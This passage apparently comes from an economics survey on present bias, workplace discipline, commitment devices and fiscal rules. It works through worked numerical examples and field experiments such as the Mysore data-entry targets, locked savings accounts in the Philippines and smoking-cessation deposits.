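If effort costs e²/2 and β is 0.8, her effort rises by 25 percent each period. In a ten-month project, she works about 7.5 times as hard in the last month as in the first, and her total effort cost is 38 percent higher than if she had spread the work evenly. Compared with spreading the work evenly, the total cost is 3 percent higher for a three-month project and more than three times as high for a 30-month project.

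### The puzzle of unadvertised discipline

Laibson doubts that the single-employer model describes many real jobs, because workers complain of overwork and rarely complain that an employer lured them into working less than they had planned. The objection is weaker against the other two models. Gottlieb and Zhang's worker has to rush at the end. Englmaier and colleagues find that when pay can't fall below zero, the employer makes a naive worker work harder than is efficient, because it can't exploit her further by cutting her pay.

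But none of these models explains why so many employers prevent slack. Firms set intermediate deadlines, require attendance, ask for progress reports and evaluate their staff often. They could instead pay for each unit of output and let people work as much as they like, but few do. Colleges similarly use graded problem sets, surprise quizzes and bans on laptops in class.

Laibson points out that these institutions hardly ever advertise such rules; a college brochure, for example, is more likely to mention a climbing wall than an attendance policy. If workers and students were sophisticated, they would value the discipline and institutions would advertise it. If they were naive, they wouldn't want it, and in the models above a firm would earn more by exploiting them. Laibson calls this the commitment puzzle.

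He answers that people choose a job by asking current employees how they like it, looking up ratings, or relying on their own experience. A real job has too many rules and possible situations for them to choose by predicting their own behaviour under its contract. Employees' reports, ratings and experience reflect what workers actually do and earn, and people remembering last month's work give no extra weight to the effort it took.

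In the example with competing employers, workers at the firm with the misleading offer have a net gain of 0.48. A firm that requires an effort of 1 and pays 1 gives its workers a net gain of 0.5, so it gets better reports and attracts more applicants. Competition therefore leads to the first best even if every worker is fully naive. The firm has no reason to advertise its discipline, because a naive applicant would see it only as a loss of freedom.

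The worker must still find it costly to leave at short notice. On the day, an effort of 1 for pay of 1 feels worth 0.3, while a rival job that allowed an effort of 0.8 for pay of 0.8 would feel worth 0.32. Even a small switching cost would keep her. Nobody imposes similar discipline at home, so Laibson's model predicts that the same person will do too little housework.

Laibson lists several reasons why reputation may work badly. Reports from current employees miss harm that appears decades later, such as a coal miner's illness, and undervalue benefits such as pensions. Unhappy employees rarely speak at recruitment events, and firms have faced accusations of paying for good online reviews. Naive people also trust their own forecasts too much to seek out other people's experience.

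The argument is coherent, but Laibson doesn't test it, and part of the puzzle has a simpler explanation. An employer who profits from effort has reason to monitor time-consistent workers too, and no reason to advertise the monitoring to people who would rather avoid it. Showing that discipline also benefits the workers requires evidence that some of them want it or gain from it.

### Factory discipline

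The economic historian Gregory Clark claimed in 1994 that workers in the Industrial Revolution gained from factory discipline. Before then, many textile workers produced cloth at home, and later some rented space on a factory floor. They chose their own hours, often taking Monday off and working long days on Thursday and Friday. Factory owners then introduced fixed hours and heavy fines, and could dismiss people for talking, whistling or looking out of the window.

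Clark thinks workers accepted workplace discipline because it made them earn more than they would have managed alone. Laibson quotes Clark: "they effectively hired the capitalists to discipline and coerce them." Many historians think instead that owners imposed the discipline, perhaps on people who had lost their land and had little choice.

Clark's most interesting evidence concerns pieceworkers, who already lost money when they idled. *Self-Control at Work* (Kaur, Kremer and Mullainathan, 2015) reports Clark's figures for 32 linen mills in Belfast in the 1890s. Of these, 29 fined workers for slight lateness, and 21 locked out pieceworkers who came a few minutes late, so the mill lost their output for the whole day.

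A lockout makes sense as a commitment, since a worker who knows she will lose a day's pay for being late gets up on time. An owner who only wants to keep expensive machines running might also use lockouts, because the threat may prevent more idle time than the lockouts cause. We therefore can't tell from the rules what the workers wanted. Kaur and colleagues investigated this by offering workers the choice.

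### An experiment with data-entry workers

Kaur and colleagues ran a 13-month experiment at a data-entry firm in Mysore, India. Full-time workers typed information from scanned images and earned 0.03 rupees for each accurate field plus 15 rupees for each day they came to work. The main analysis covers 102 workers over the eight months when the experiment varied both contracts and paydays.

The researchers compared the standard contract with one that could pay less but never more. Under the second contract, a worker earned the normal rate if she met a daily target, but only half that rate on everything she had typed if she missed it. With a target of 4,000 fields, she would get 120 rupees for 4,000 fields but about 60 for 3,999, plus the attendance fee.

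A sophisticated present-biased worker can gain from such a target, although a time-consistent worker cannot. The worker from the first section, who has β = 0.8 and earns 1 per unit of effort, plans an effort of 1 but delivers 0.8 without a target. If she sets a target of 1, reaching it feels worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 on the day, while her best option below the target, an effort of 0.4, feels worth only 0.08. She therefore delivers the effort she planned, and her long-run payoff rises from 0.48 to 0.5.

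Each day, each worker had an equal chance of getting each of four arrangements: the standard contract, a target set by the researchers, a target she chose that morning, or a target she chose the evening before. A worker choosing her own target could pick zero, which gave her the standard contract. All workers had about two weeks of training, including practice with both contracts.

When workers could choose, they set a positive target 36 percent of the time, or 28 percent if absent workers are counted as choosing zero. A sixth of workers never set a target, while the top quarter set one at least 60 percent of the time. The targets were demanding enough that the researchers estimate workers would have missed them on 9.1 percent of days under the standard contract. They actually missed them on 2.6 percent of days.

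Letting workers choose whether to set a target raised average output by 2 percent. Since they set one only about a third of the time, this implies an increase of around 6 percent on the days when they did. To judge the size of this effect, the researchers later raised the piece rate by a third for some days, and output rose by 11 percent. Setting a target therefore raised output by as much as a piece-rate increase of about 18 percent would. In the β-δ model, this means β is at most about 0.85 on average among those who set targets.

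Targets set by the researchers also raised output when they were high enough, but did not significantly raise earnings. Workers missed them on 8.6 to 14.1 percent of days, depending on how high the targets were, and lost half their piece-rate pay each time. Workers who chose their own targets earned more on average, although the increase was clear only when they chose the evening before.

### The rise over the pay week

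The second part of the experiment varied when people got paid. The researchers paid everyone weekly but randomly assigned workers to a Tuesday, Thursday or Saturday payday, to separate the effect of payday from that of the weekend.

Output was 8 percent higher at the end of the pay week than at the beginning, partly because workers came to work more often. Kaur and colleagues calculate that workers would have to discount pay by about 4 percent a day to produce this rise. A time-consistent person who discounted at that rate would value a payment a year away at less than a millionth of the same payment today.

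The increase was gradual, but under β-δ discounting with daily periods, output should rise only on payday, because β applies equally to a delay of one day and one of six. A hyperbola fits better, since its discount rate keeps falling as the delay lengthens. The effect also suggests that many of these workers had little saved, unlike the worker in the first section who didn't care whether her salary came on Friday or Monday.

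Clark found a similar pattern among English workers before the Industrial Revolution. It also appears among salespeople in large American firms, who sell most in the last quarter of the financial year, when firms calculate and pay bonuses.

### The same workers respond to both

Impatience alone could explain why output rose over the pay week, and confusion could explain why some workers chose a contract with a target, which could only cost them money. The strongest evidence for present bias is that the same workers tended to do both. Kaur and colleagues measured how much more each worker produced on paydays under the standard contract. Those with above-average increases set a target 13.8 percentage points more often than the rest.

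| | Large payday effect | Small payday effect |
|---|---|---|
| Change in daily output when they could choose a target | About +400 fields | −69 fields |
| Change in daily earnings when they could choose a target | +13 rupees | −2 rupees |
| Change in daily earnings when researchers set a target | +10 rupees | −4 rupees |
| Days on which they missed a target they had chosen | 5.2% | 0.8% |

Average output was about 5,300 fields a day, and average earnings were 173 rupees. The first three figures for workers with a small payday effect are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

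Workers with a large payday effect initially chose targets about as often as other workers, but after two months they chose them 20.6 percentage points more often. The payday effect did not fade with experience. This pattern is consistent with workers keeping the same bias but gradually learning whether targets helped them.

Kaur and colleagues also found that choosing targets helped the first group less on paydays, when present bias should matter less. This evidence is weaker, since some workers will have entered that group only because they happened to have a few very good paydays under the standard contract, which alone would make targets look less useful on paydays. In the other group, targets seemed to help more on paydays, which fits this statistical explanation better than the theory.

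### Other explanations and a failed prediction

The workers probably understood the contracts. They scored 93 percent on average in a test of the rules, and better-educated workers chose targets more often. The workers also had little reason to choose targets to impress the employer, who could see their output directly, had hired them for a single contract and gave no reference letters.

Weekly income targets do not explain why workers hurried before payday, because workers with such targets would have slowed down after an unusually productive day, and these workers did not.

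A target may also motivate people because they enjoy reaching it. The experiment can't rule this out, because every target combined a goal with a financial penalty. But this enjoyment wouldn't explain why output rose before payday, or why the workers most affected by payday chose more targets.

Workers with present bias should want a higher target the evening before work than on the morning itself, but on average the workers in the study chose about the same target at both times. Kaur and colleagues suggest that uncertainty hid the difference, because some computers slowed down badly when the office network was busy and workers knew more about the network in the morning. On reliable computers, workers set a target 6.6 percentage points more often in the evening than in the morning, while on unreliable ones they did so 1.6 points less often. This pattern supports the explanation, but the researchers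 looked for it only after the prediction had failed.

Workers' choices between sums of money at different dates did not predict who worked harder near payday. This agrees with laboratory evidence that such choices are a poor guide to present bias over effort. *The Journal of Political Economy published this correction* quotes a later correction to the article, which concerned a misquoted anecdote about Chinese boatmen and did not affect the experiment.

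The results support Clark's view for some workers. In a survey at the end of the experiment, about 70 percent agreed that rules against absence would help them come to work more often, but 24 percent disagreed. Unlike nineteenth-century millworkers, the workers in the experiment chose their targets freely, day by day, and could return to the standard contract the next time they had a choice. These choices are evidence that people may want some discipline, but they provide little evidence about whether people would accept fines for whistling.

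### Who loses when everyone faces the same rules

Discipline that helps a present-biased worker can harm a time-consistent colleague. Suppose a worker earns 1 per unit of effort, and effort costs e²/2 on good days and e² on bad ones, each equally likely. A time-consistent worker chooses an effort of 1 on good days and 0.5 on bad ones, for an average net gain of 0.375. If the employer requires the same effort every day, the best level is 2/3, which gives every worker an average of 0.333.

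| | Free to choose | Fixed effort of 2/3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 0.375 | 0.333 | −0.042 |
| β = 0.8 | 0.360 | 0.333 | −0.027 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.333 | +0.052 |

The rule helps only workers whose β is below 2/3. A worker with β = 0.8 has present bias but still does better without the rule, because the rule makes her work even less on good days than she would choose to, and too hard on bad days.

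Employers could offer different contracts to different workers, but they can't observe each worker's β. In a companion paper, Kaur and colleagues study risk-averse workers whose output depends partly on luck. Present-biased workers need steep incentives, which expose them to risk, or costly monitoring such as a ban on working from home. With free entry of firms, time-consistent workers may also have to accept steep incentives or monitoring, or else share a contract with less productive colleagues and earn lower wages. This reverses the usual result in models with naive agents, where people who understand the contract benefit at the expense of those who don't.

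Competition therefore may not produce the right amount of discipline, even if many workers want some. Kaur and colleagues conclude that limits on working hours or monitoring could make workers better off overall, whereas Clark's view implies that such limits are unnecessary. The experiment can't show how strict the limits should be, because it measured output and earnings but not how much the workers disliked the extra effort.

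## Rules that bind later selves

A rule that fixes a worker's effort in advance works poorly on days when the task is unusually hard. Someone who makes rules for her own future has a similar difficulty. She knows her later selves will favour the present, but not what they will need. *Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Amador, Werning and Angeletos, 2006) treats this as a contract problem in which the earlier self is the principal and the later self is the agent.

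### The best cap on spending

In their model, a person makes a rule in period 0. In period 1 she learns how much she needs money, θ, and divides a fixed sum between spending c at once and saving k for period 2. In period 0 she wants her later self to maximise

θU(c) + W(k),

where U and W are the utilities of the two amounts. When the time comes, she maximises

θU(c) + βW(k).

The earlier self is sophisticated, so she foresees this. If an outsider could verify θ, the rule could state the right amount for each need. But the later self alone knows θ, so the earlier self can only remove some options and let the later self choose among the rest.

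Suppose she has $1,800, β is 0.8, and θ is equally likely to take any value between 0.5 and 1.5. With logarithmic utility in both periods, the earlier self wants her to spend 1,800 × θ/(θ + 1). Left alone, she spends 1,800 × θ/(θ + 0.8), the amount an unbiased person would spend if her need were θ/0.8. When θ is above 1.2, θ/0.8 is above 1.5, so she wants to spend more than even the greatest possible need would justify. The earlier self has no reason to let her choose among such amounts.

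The best cap is stricter than that. It starts to bind at the need θp for which

E[θ | θ ≥ θp] = θp/β.

The left side is the average need when the cap binds. In the example, θp is 1, because needs between 1 and 1.5 average 1.25, which equals 1/0.8. A later self with a need of 1 would spend $1,000, so the cap is $1,000 and the minimum saving is $800. Raising the cap slightly would help her when her need is above 1.25 and harm her when it is between 1 and 1.25, and at $1,000 these two effects balance.

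| Need θ | Earlier self's plan | Free choice | With the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $600 | $692 | $692 |
| 1 | $900 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 1.25 | $1,000 | $1,098 | $1,000 |
| 1.5 | $1,080 | $1,174 | $1,000 |

Compared with the earlier self's plan, free choice lowers her utility by an average of 0.0122 units, and the cap reduces this loss to 0.0072. Fixing her spending at $900, the best single amount, would raise it to 0.0218, so with this much uncertainty a complete commitment is worse than none. But with a stronger bias of β = 0.5, the cap binds at every need, and the best rule fixes her spending at $900. With β = 0.9, the cap is $1,038 and binds only when her need is above about 1.23.

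Amador and colleagues prove that some minimum level of saving is always part of the best rule if needs have an upper limit. It is the whole rule if and only if

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises towards θp, where F(θ) is the probability of a need below θ and f(θ) is the density. In the example this expression is 1.2θ − 0.5, which always rises. For β = 0.8, the condition fails only where the density drops by more than about 6 percent for each 1 percent increase in θ.

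Where needs become less common fast enough as they get larger, the earlier self can do better by also forbidding a range of amounts below the spending cap. Later selves who would have chosen an amount in that range must then spend a little more or a little less. Most spend less, as the earlier self wants, because smaller needs are much more common than larger ones in that range.

The result depends on knowing the greatest possible need. Some distributions of need have no upper limit, so any request might be justified, and for some of these it is best to have no rule. The cap also matters less if needs come in only a few, very different sizes. If θ could only be 0.5 or 1.5, the earlier self could offer a choice between spending $600 and spending $1,080. When θ is 0.5, the later self would like to spend somewhat more than $600, but she prefers $600 to $1,080, so she makes the right choice.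 This works for any β above about 0.58.

In the main example, the saver can create the cap herself by putting $800 in an account she can't touch until period 2. The same model applies to a government that makes people contribute to a pension, or a constitution that limits public spending. Amador and colleagues also extend it to people who can resist temptation with effort. The best rule still includes a minimum level of saving, which also spares them some of that effort.

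### Penalties and escape clauses

In the first section, an employer corrected a worker's bias by raising her rate of pay, without limiting her choices. A tax on early spending could similarly correct the saver's bias, but the revenue has to go to someone. If savers got it back in equal shares, those with small needs would gain at the expense of those with large ones. Amador and colleagues rule out such transfers in order to study commitment separately from redistribution. The money from a penalty is therefore wasted in their model, and sometimes a cap alone is the best rule. They find that a penalty may help when there are three possible levels of need and the middle one is rare, because the saver then seldom pays it.

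A rule with an escape clause can be better than one without if someone can verify that the agent needs the exception. *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2020) studies a principal who can verify the agent's information at a cost. If the cost is low enough, the best rule lets the agent either choose any amount below a threshold or request verification and receive the efficient amount above it. If the cost is higher, the principal may require verification only for intermediate amounts.

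In the saver's example, the cap lowers her utility by about 0.010 units when her need is 1.5, so a check is worth making if it lowers her utility by less than that. The clause also allows a tighter cap, since the cap no longer binds the people with the greatest needs.

### Why a government or a board can be present-biased

Economists apply the same model to public budgets, with society as the principal and the government as the agent. Governments can have a present bias because they may lose office. Halac and Yared (2014), in *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Persistent Shocks*, suggest reading β as the probability that a policymaker will still be part of the government in later periods. A minister who values public spending more when she controls it will want to spend while she is in office.

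A group can also be present-biased when none of its members are. Halac and Yared report that Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved that when people's time preferences differ, every method of combining them that respects unanimity is time-inconsistent, unless it follows only one person's preferences. Adding up everyone's utility produces a present bias.

For example, suppose a board maximises the average utility of its two members, who both discount exponentially, one with δ = 0.5 and the other with δ = 0.9. Its weight on a payoff one year away is (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7, falling to 0.53 for two years and 0.427 for three. The board's discount rate is therefore 30 percent in the first year, 24 percent in the second and 19 percent in the third. The rate falls because both members give present payoffs full weight, but the impatient one gives distant payoffs very little, so the board's weight on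 those comes mostly from the patient member.

The board must choose between a project that gives each member 10 units in year 2 and one that gives each 13 units in year 3. In advance, it values these at 5.3 and about 5.6, so it plans to wait. In year 2, it compares 10 with 0.7 × 13 = 9.1 and takes the 10, although neither member's preferences have changed. The board would keep to its plan if the patient member's weight grew to 76 percent by then, but boards usually keep weighting their members equally.

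### Deficit limits that governments can break

A government can usually break its own rule, unlike the saver with an untouchable account. Ninety-two countries had fiscal rules in 2015, up from seven in 1990, and according to the International Monetary Fund governments comply with them only about half the time. In *Fiscal Rules and Discretion Under Limited Enforcement*, Halac and Yared (2022) ask what rule is best when society can enforce it only by threatening penalties that are limited in size and hurt society as well as the government.

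With a need of 1.5 and a cap of $1,000, the saver would pay up to $34 to be free to spend what she likes, so a fine has to be at least that large to make her comply. If the largest possible fine were only $6.50, the cap would have to rise to about $1,100 before she would respect it.

Society can instead set a tighter limit that most governments respect, and let those with the greatest needs break it and suffer the maximum penalty. Halac and Yared show that this is better if and only if penalties are weak and very high needs are relatively unlikely. When all needs are equally likely, as in the saver's example, it is always better to loosen the limit until nobody breaks it.

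In either case, the best rule uses no penalty or the largest one available, because milder penalties also hurt society and deter less overspending. If penalties hurt only the government, gradual ones would be best, because they could make it bear the full cost of its borrowing and lead to the first-best outcome.

Halac and Yared conclude that countries with weak enforcement should set looser limits and expect more breaches. A country that strengthens enforcement, for instance by setting up an independent fiscal council, should also tighten its limit. The evidence they cite partly fits this, since breaches are more common where enforcement is weak and after bad shocks. But countries break their rules half the time, which seems too often if breaches are reserved for rare emergencies, so many real limits may be too tight for the penalties that enforce them.

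Some penalties come from outside the government. In the European Union, countries that broke the rules paid interest rates 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points further above the benchmark than countries that complied, though a weak budget could cause both the breach and the higher rate. When nobody outside enforces the rule, Halac and Yared find that the penalty is temporary overspending. Chile's government broke its rule in 2009, and the next administration kept ignoring it.

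### Using tomorrow's rule to discipline today's spending

The threat of lax rules can be useful even when the government can't break the current one. In the model of Amador and colleagues, needs in different periods are independent. Halac and Yared consider needs that tend to persist, as when a recession lasts several years.

In their three-period example, a government's need is either 2 or 3 each year, with δ = 0.9 and β = 0.6. Suppose the need has an 80 percent chance of staying the same from one year to the next. A government with a low need wants to claim a high one to spend more. After a year of high need, the best rule for the next year alone would make the government save 46.3 percent of its remaining resources. Suppose the rule instead requires only 44.3 percent after a year of high spending. This lowers expected utility by about 0.004 for a government whose need really was high,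 and by about 0.012 for one that exaggerated, because its need will probably be low again next year and it will then save too little. The looser rule therefore discourages exaggeration while harming honest governments only slightly.

If needs were independent from year to year, both governments would lose the same amount and the threat would achieve nothing. With persistent needs, the best long-term rule loosens after each year of high spending and becomes strict again after a year of low need. A long run of bad years can push the government to the maximum possible debt.

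This rule also requires society to keep a promise it will later regret, because once the exaggeration is no longer a danger, everyone would prefer to restore the 46.3 percent. If governments can rewrite next year's rule each year, the looser rule is not credible, leaving a debt limit that depends only on the current debt and the last observed need.

Bond and Sigurdsson (2018), in *Commitment Contracts*, also use later periods to get the present self to report her situation truthfully. They ask when a contract can give someone exactly the spending she planned for each situation, which would combine full commitment with full flexibility. Their main condition is that when she wants to consume a lot today, extra money is worth little to her at future dates.

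Suppose someone with β = 0.6 has $300 for two months and will have one large expense. Her need is 2 in the month of the expense and 1 in the other. Her earlier self wants her to spend $200 in the expensive month and $100 in the other, so the contract lets her choose between spending $200 in the first month and $100 in the second, or the reverse. If the expense is still to come, taking $200 now would gain her 0.69 units of utility and lose her 1.39 next month, which she discounts to 0.83. She therefore takes $100 now, as her earlier self wanted.

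The contract fails if next month's need is 1 whatever this month's need is. The right plans are $200 followed by $100 when this month's need is 2, and $150 each month when it is 1. When her need is 1, she would gain 0.29 from taking $200 now, and the later loss would feel like only 0.24, so she takes the $200.

### Selling commitment to people who differ

These rules suit cases where the designer knows the person's β. A bank that sells savings accounts has customers with different degrees of bias and usually can't tell them apart. Simone Galperti studied such a seller in 2015, assuming that customers understand their own bias. If the seller can observe how biased each customer is, even a monopolist offers everyone the efficient amount of flexibility, because it can charge them for that flexibility.

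If the seller can't observe how biased a customer is, a customer with little bias could buy the account designed for someone with more, and would make good use of any flexibility it has. To discourage her, the seller makes that account more rigid than it should be. The seller also adds options to the less biased customer's account that she will never use, so that a more biased customer, who would be tempted by them, won't buy it. The people who most need commitment therefore get too little flexibility. A planner who doesn't seek profit might do the same.

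### Who would tear up the contract

The large-expense contract works as long as the person can choose only between its two plans. But when the expense is still to come, she would rather spend $136 this month than the $100 she planned. She would therefore want an advance, and the other party may have no reason to refuse.

The saver can also change her contract. Suppose a bank holds her $800 and her need turns out to be 1.5. She would pay up to $34 for early access, and releasing the money costs the bank nothing, so both gain from the change. Only her earlier self would object, and that self no longer has a say. If the saver pays the full $34, she is worse off by her earlier self's standard than if she had never opened the account.

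The parties to an employment contract can undo it in the same way. The worker in the first section, whose β is 0.8, agreed to an effort of 1 for pay of 1. On the day of the work, an effort of 0.8 for pay of 0.775 feels just as good to her and gives the employer a profit of 0.025 instead of nothing. If they make this change, her long-run gain falls from 0.5 to 0.455, which is less than the 0.48 she would have gained in an ordinary job that paid 1 per unit of effort. A sophisticated worker will therefore value the commitment only if the employer can't relax it.

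In Cetemen and colleagues' model, the principal can propose new terms at any moment, and the old terms stay in force if the agent refuses. A contract is renegotiation-proof if no later self of the principal wants to propose a change that the agent would accept. The principal's first self can therefore promise only what her later selves will be willing to carry out.

Cetemen and colleagues assume that both sides understand their own future preferences and give up their outside options when the contract begins, so neither can threaten to leave. But a saver or borrower can often leave, or sign a second contract elsewhere.

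### Rival contracts and the freedom to leave

Gottlieb and Zhang find that commitment disappears if a consumer can sign contracts with several firms at once, as people do with credit cards. A second lender can always advance the money that the first contract reserved for later.

In the three-period example from the section on loans, an exclusive contract with competing lenders gave a naive consumer with β = 1/2 and an income of 1 an outcome worth 1.67 by her long-run preferences. If she can borrow and save anywhere, she consumes 2/3 in the first period, 4/15 in the second and 1/15 in the third, which is worth 1.59. A longer contract doesn't eliminate the loss when rivals can lend to her.

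The freedom to abandon a contract can instead protect the consumer. Suppose she earns a third of her income in each period and can walk away from any contract without owing anything. Nobody will lend to her, because she would leave before repaying. She has to live on her income as it arrives, and consuming a third in each period is worth 1.73, the best possible outcome.

This protection depends on when she earns her income. If all of it came in the last period, she would have nothing to live on until then, and the outcome would be worth only 1. Gottlieb and Zhang show more generally that over a fixed period, the freedom to leave can help consumers whose bias is strong enough. It can't help when the contract is long enough, because their main theorem implies that the exclusive contract is then already close to efficient.

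### Provisions that keep a rule in force

The simplest protection against renegotiation is to require the consent of someone who gains nothing from it. For example, a trustee who can't take a fee has no financial motive to release savings early, whereas a bank can profit from doing so. A law that forbids pension funds to pay out before a certain age also prevents renegotiation, although a present-biased legislature may change it.

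Contracts with exit penalties must also specify who receives the money. In the saver's example, an exit fee of more than $34 would keep her to the cap whatever her need. But if the bank collects the fee, it will accept a smaller one, because it gets nothing if she stays. The contract must therefore send the fee to a third party and bar the bank from waiving it. A fee too small to deter a saver leaves her worse off than no fee, because she pays it and spends her savings anyway. This may have happened in a savings experiment reported in John's *When Commitment Fails*, where 55 percent of clients defaulted and lost money to penalties they had chosen.

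Even a large fee paid to a third party won't stop the saver from borrowing elsewhere against her $800. An exclusive contract has to prevent this, for example by barring the use of the savings as collateral and making later lenders' claims unenforceable. The contract can ban outside loans and still let her leave. The right to leave discourages lenders if leaving cancels her future debts, as in Gottlieb and Zhang's example, but it defeats the purpose of the account if leaving releases her savings.

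A waiting period can remove the bias instead of overpowering it. If the saver has to give notice one period ahead, β applies equally to the spending and its cost. A saver who already knows her need will be 1.5 would then ask for $1,080, the amount her earlier self would have wanted, instead of the $1,174 she would take on the spot. A fiscal rule that binds for the current year, but that the government can change in advance for the next, uses the same principle. Halac and Yared note that such a rule does as well as the best permanent rule if needs are independent from year to year.

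Waiting periods suit needs that people can foresee, but do little to help someone whose boiler breaks down today. Their ideal length depends on how people discount the future. In the β-δ model, any delay that moves the spending out of the present removes the bias. Under hyperbolic discounting, which fitted the behaviour of the Indian data-entry workers better, the bias fades gradually, so a short wait removes only part of it.

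## Whether people choose commitment and gain from it

In theory, a person who foresees her own present bias should want commitments like the saver's locked account. Economists have tested this by offering people restrictions and penalties that bring no other benefit. *Who Chooses Commitment?* (Carrera, Royer and colleagues, 2019) lists 33 such studies. An average of 22 percent of participants accepted a penalty that put their own money at risk, compared with 47 percent when the money came from the researchers. In two studies of online gaming, 35 and 79 percent agreed to restrict their own access.

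### Locked savings

In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006) worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to offer 710 of its current and former clients an account that blocked withdrawals until a date or balance the client chose. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, and 202 people (28 percent) opened it. Women whose answers to survey questions about money suggested present bias were more likely to open the account, but the link was weak for men.

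After a year, average savings at the bank had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more among clients assigned to be offered a locked account than in a control group. This difference was about 80 percent of what they had at the start, but the estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10 percent level. Savings also grew by 288 pesos more than among clients who only had a home visit encouraging them to save, but that difference could be due to chance. The offer had a clearer effect on how many people saved more. The share of clients whose savings grew was 10 percentage points higher than in the control group, and about 6 points higher than among those who only had the visit.

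The account stopped people from withdrawing but gave most of them no reason to deposit. Half of those who opened one never paid in again, and only 6 of the 62 who had set a target amount reached it within the year. However, 110 accounts reached their chosen date in that time, and all but one of their owners locked the money up again. This suggests that few regretted the commitment, although people with small balances gave up little by locking them up again.

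### Money staked on giving up smoking

In *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines an account where they could deposit money for six months before a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and otherwise it went to charity. Only 11 percent signed up. Even so, smokers who were offered the account were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test than a control group, and the effect persisted at twelve months.

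Of those who signed up, 66 percent failed, and John reports that they lost an average of 277 pesos. If the offer affected only those who accepted it, it led about 27 percent of them to quit (3 divided by 11), most of the 34 percent who passed. Giving up smoking is worth far more than 277 pesos, so a contract that most people fail can still do more good than harm on average.

Part of the effect may have come from frequent contact with deposit collectors rather than from the penalty. J-PAL's summary of the study, *CARES Commitment Savings for Smoking Cessation in the Philippines*, notes that some clients had this contact. Giné and colleagues disclose that Karlan was president of stickK, which offers commitment contracts online, and that Zinman advised it.

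### Penalties that are too weak

A person who chooses her own penalty may misjudge how large it has to be. Suppose that making a deposit lowers her utility by 10 now and raises it by 12 later. Her β is 0.6, but she believes it is 0.8. She expects to value the benefit at only 0.8 × 12 = 9.6 when she has to make the deposit, which is less than 10, so she knows she needs a penalty. She thinks a penalty of 0.5 will be enough, because 0.8 × 12.5 = 10. But she actually values the benefit and the avoided penalty at only 0.6 × 12.5 = 7.5, so she doesn't make the deposit and incurs the penalty as well. She would have needed a penalty of about 4.67 to make the deposit.

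A larger penalty would protect her from this mistake, but she would lose more if an emergency made the deposit impossible. Suppose the chance of such an emergency is 40 percent. A sophisticated person with the same β knows that she needs a penalty of 4.67. She has a 60 percent chance of gaining 2 and a 40 percent chance of losing 4.67, an average loss of 0.67, so she refuses. The partly naive person expects to gain 2 or lose only 0.5, an average gain of 1, so she signs. A fully naive person sees no need for a penalty, so the contract attracts only the partly naive person, whom it harms.

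John's experiment with 913 people in low-income areas of the Philippines suggests that some people choose commitment when it is offered. Half of them were offered an account that required fixed deposits every week or two. Clients chose their own penalty for default, which went to charity, and 27 percent accepted the offer. Another quarter were offered a locked account like the one Ashraf and colleagues had studied, and 42 percent accepted.

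Offering fixed deposits raised average savings at the bank by 429 pesos, about three days' wages, by the dates people had planned to spend the money. Offering the locked account raised them by 148 pesos. But the 55 percent of clients who defaulted on their fixed deposits paid a penalty of 150 to 300 pesos, about a day's wage. Most clients either stopped right after opening the account or completed the whole plan. If emergencies had caused the defaults, more people should have stopped partway.

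John measured sophistication by combining signs of inconsistent choices with people's reports of temptation. Among people whose choices were equally inconsistent, the more sophisticated were less likely to open the account. The more sophisticated people who did open it chose higher penalties and defaulted less often, as in the example. People may also have signed up and then defaulted because of optimism about income, conflict within households or persuasion by the bank's marketers.

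John also compared how often people kept to commitments in other studies.

| Commitment | Accepted | Kept to it | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaying for doctor's visits for high blood pressure, India | 14% | 34% (at least one visit) | 90–135 rupees |
| Never going 14 days without a gym visit | 12% | 63% | $58 on average |
| Making a pay-out depend on an alcohol test, India | 49% if free, 32% if costly | 63% | 30–60 rupees a day |
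| Betting on one's own weight loss | Not measured | 20% | $143 on average |

The data-entry workers in India are an exception, since they rarely missed the targets they chose. John notes that they faced a large penalty and set cautious targets. *Do You Know Your Future Self?* (Innovations for Poverty Action, 2022) suggests that programmes offering commitments may need rethinking, or at least safeguards, if they hurt more people than they help.

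### Why a sophisticated person may refuse

Even a commitment that is sure to work may not be worth having. In *Why don't present-biased agents make commitments?*, Laibson (2015) models someone who has one task to do and whose effort cost varies at random from day to day. Each day of delay costs her L. Before the first day, she can set a deadline that forces her to do the task that day or leave herself free to do it later. The deadline prevents procrastination, but it also stops her from waiting for a day when the effort cost is low.

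If she is free, she does the task when its cost is at most β(L + V), where V is the total cost she expects from the next day onwards. Suppose β is 0.7, L is $5 and the average effort cost is $20. The partly naive person believes her β is 0.85. The table compares a case in which effort costs vary widely with one in which they don't.

| Range of daily effort costs | With the deadline | Free, sophisticated | Free, partly naive: expected | Free, partly naive: actual |
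|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 to $40 | $20.00 | $15.97 | $15.23 | $16.20 |
| $15 to $25 | $20.00 | $23.07 | $20.72 | $28.15 |

When effort costs vary widely, nobody wants the deadline even if it is free. Someone without present bias would expect a total cost of $15, and the bias adds less than a dollar to that for the sophisticated person.

When effort costs vary little, the sophisticated person gains less by waiting, and the deadline saves her $3.07. She would accept it if it were free but not if it cost $5, Laibson's rough estimate of the price and trouble of setting up a commitment. The partly naive person would gain the most from the deadline, $8.15, but would pay at most 72 cents for it.

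Laibson concludes that present bias doesn't generally lead people to want commitment, though they may still want it when it's free or nearly free. This fits a laboratory experiment by Augenblick and colleagues, in which 59 percent of participants accepted a free commitment but far fewer would pay even a small price for one.

### Committing to more visits and to fewer

Many people in experiments accept commitment, which is puzzling if uncertainty makes it unattractive. Carrera and colleagues suspected that some accept by mistake, or because they feel they ought to say yes. To test this, they asked 1,248 members of a fitness centre in a large Midwestern city questions online, then recorded their visits for four weeks.

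The researchers measured present bias without relying on commitment choices. They asked members how often they would come if they earned various amounts per visit, up to $12, and what fixed sum they would give up for each incentive. They then assigned incentives to most members at random. Without an incentive, members expected to come 11.5 times but came 7.2 times. At $7 a visit, they expected to come 17.7 times but came 13.3 times.

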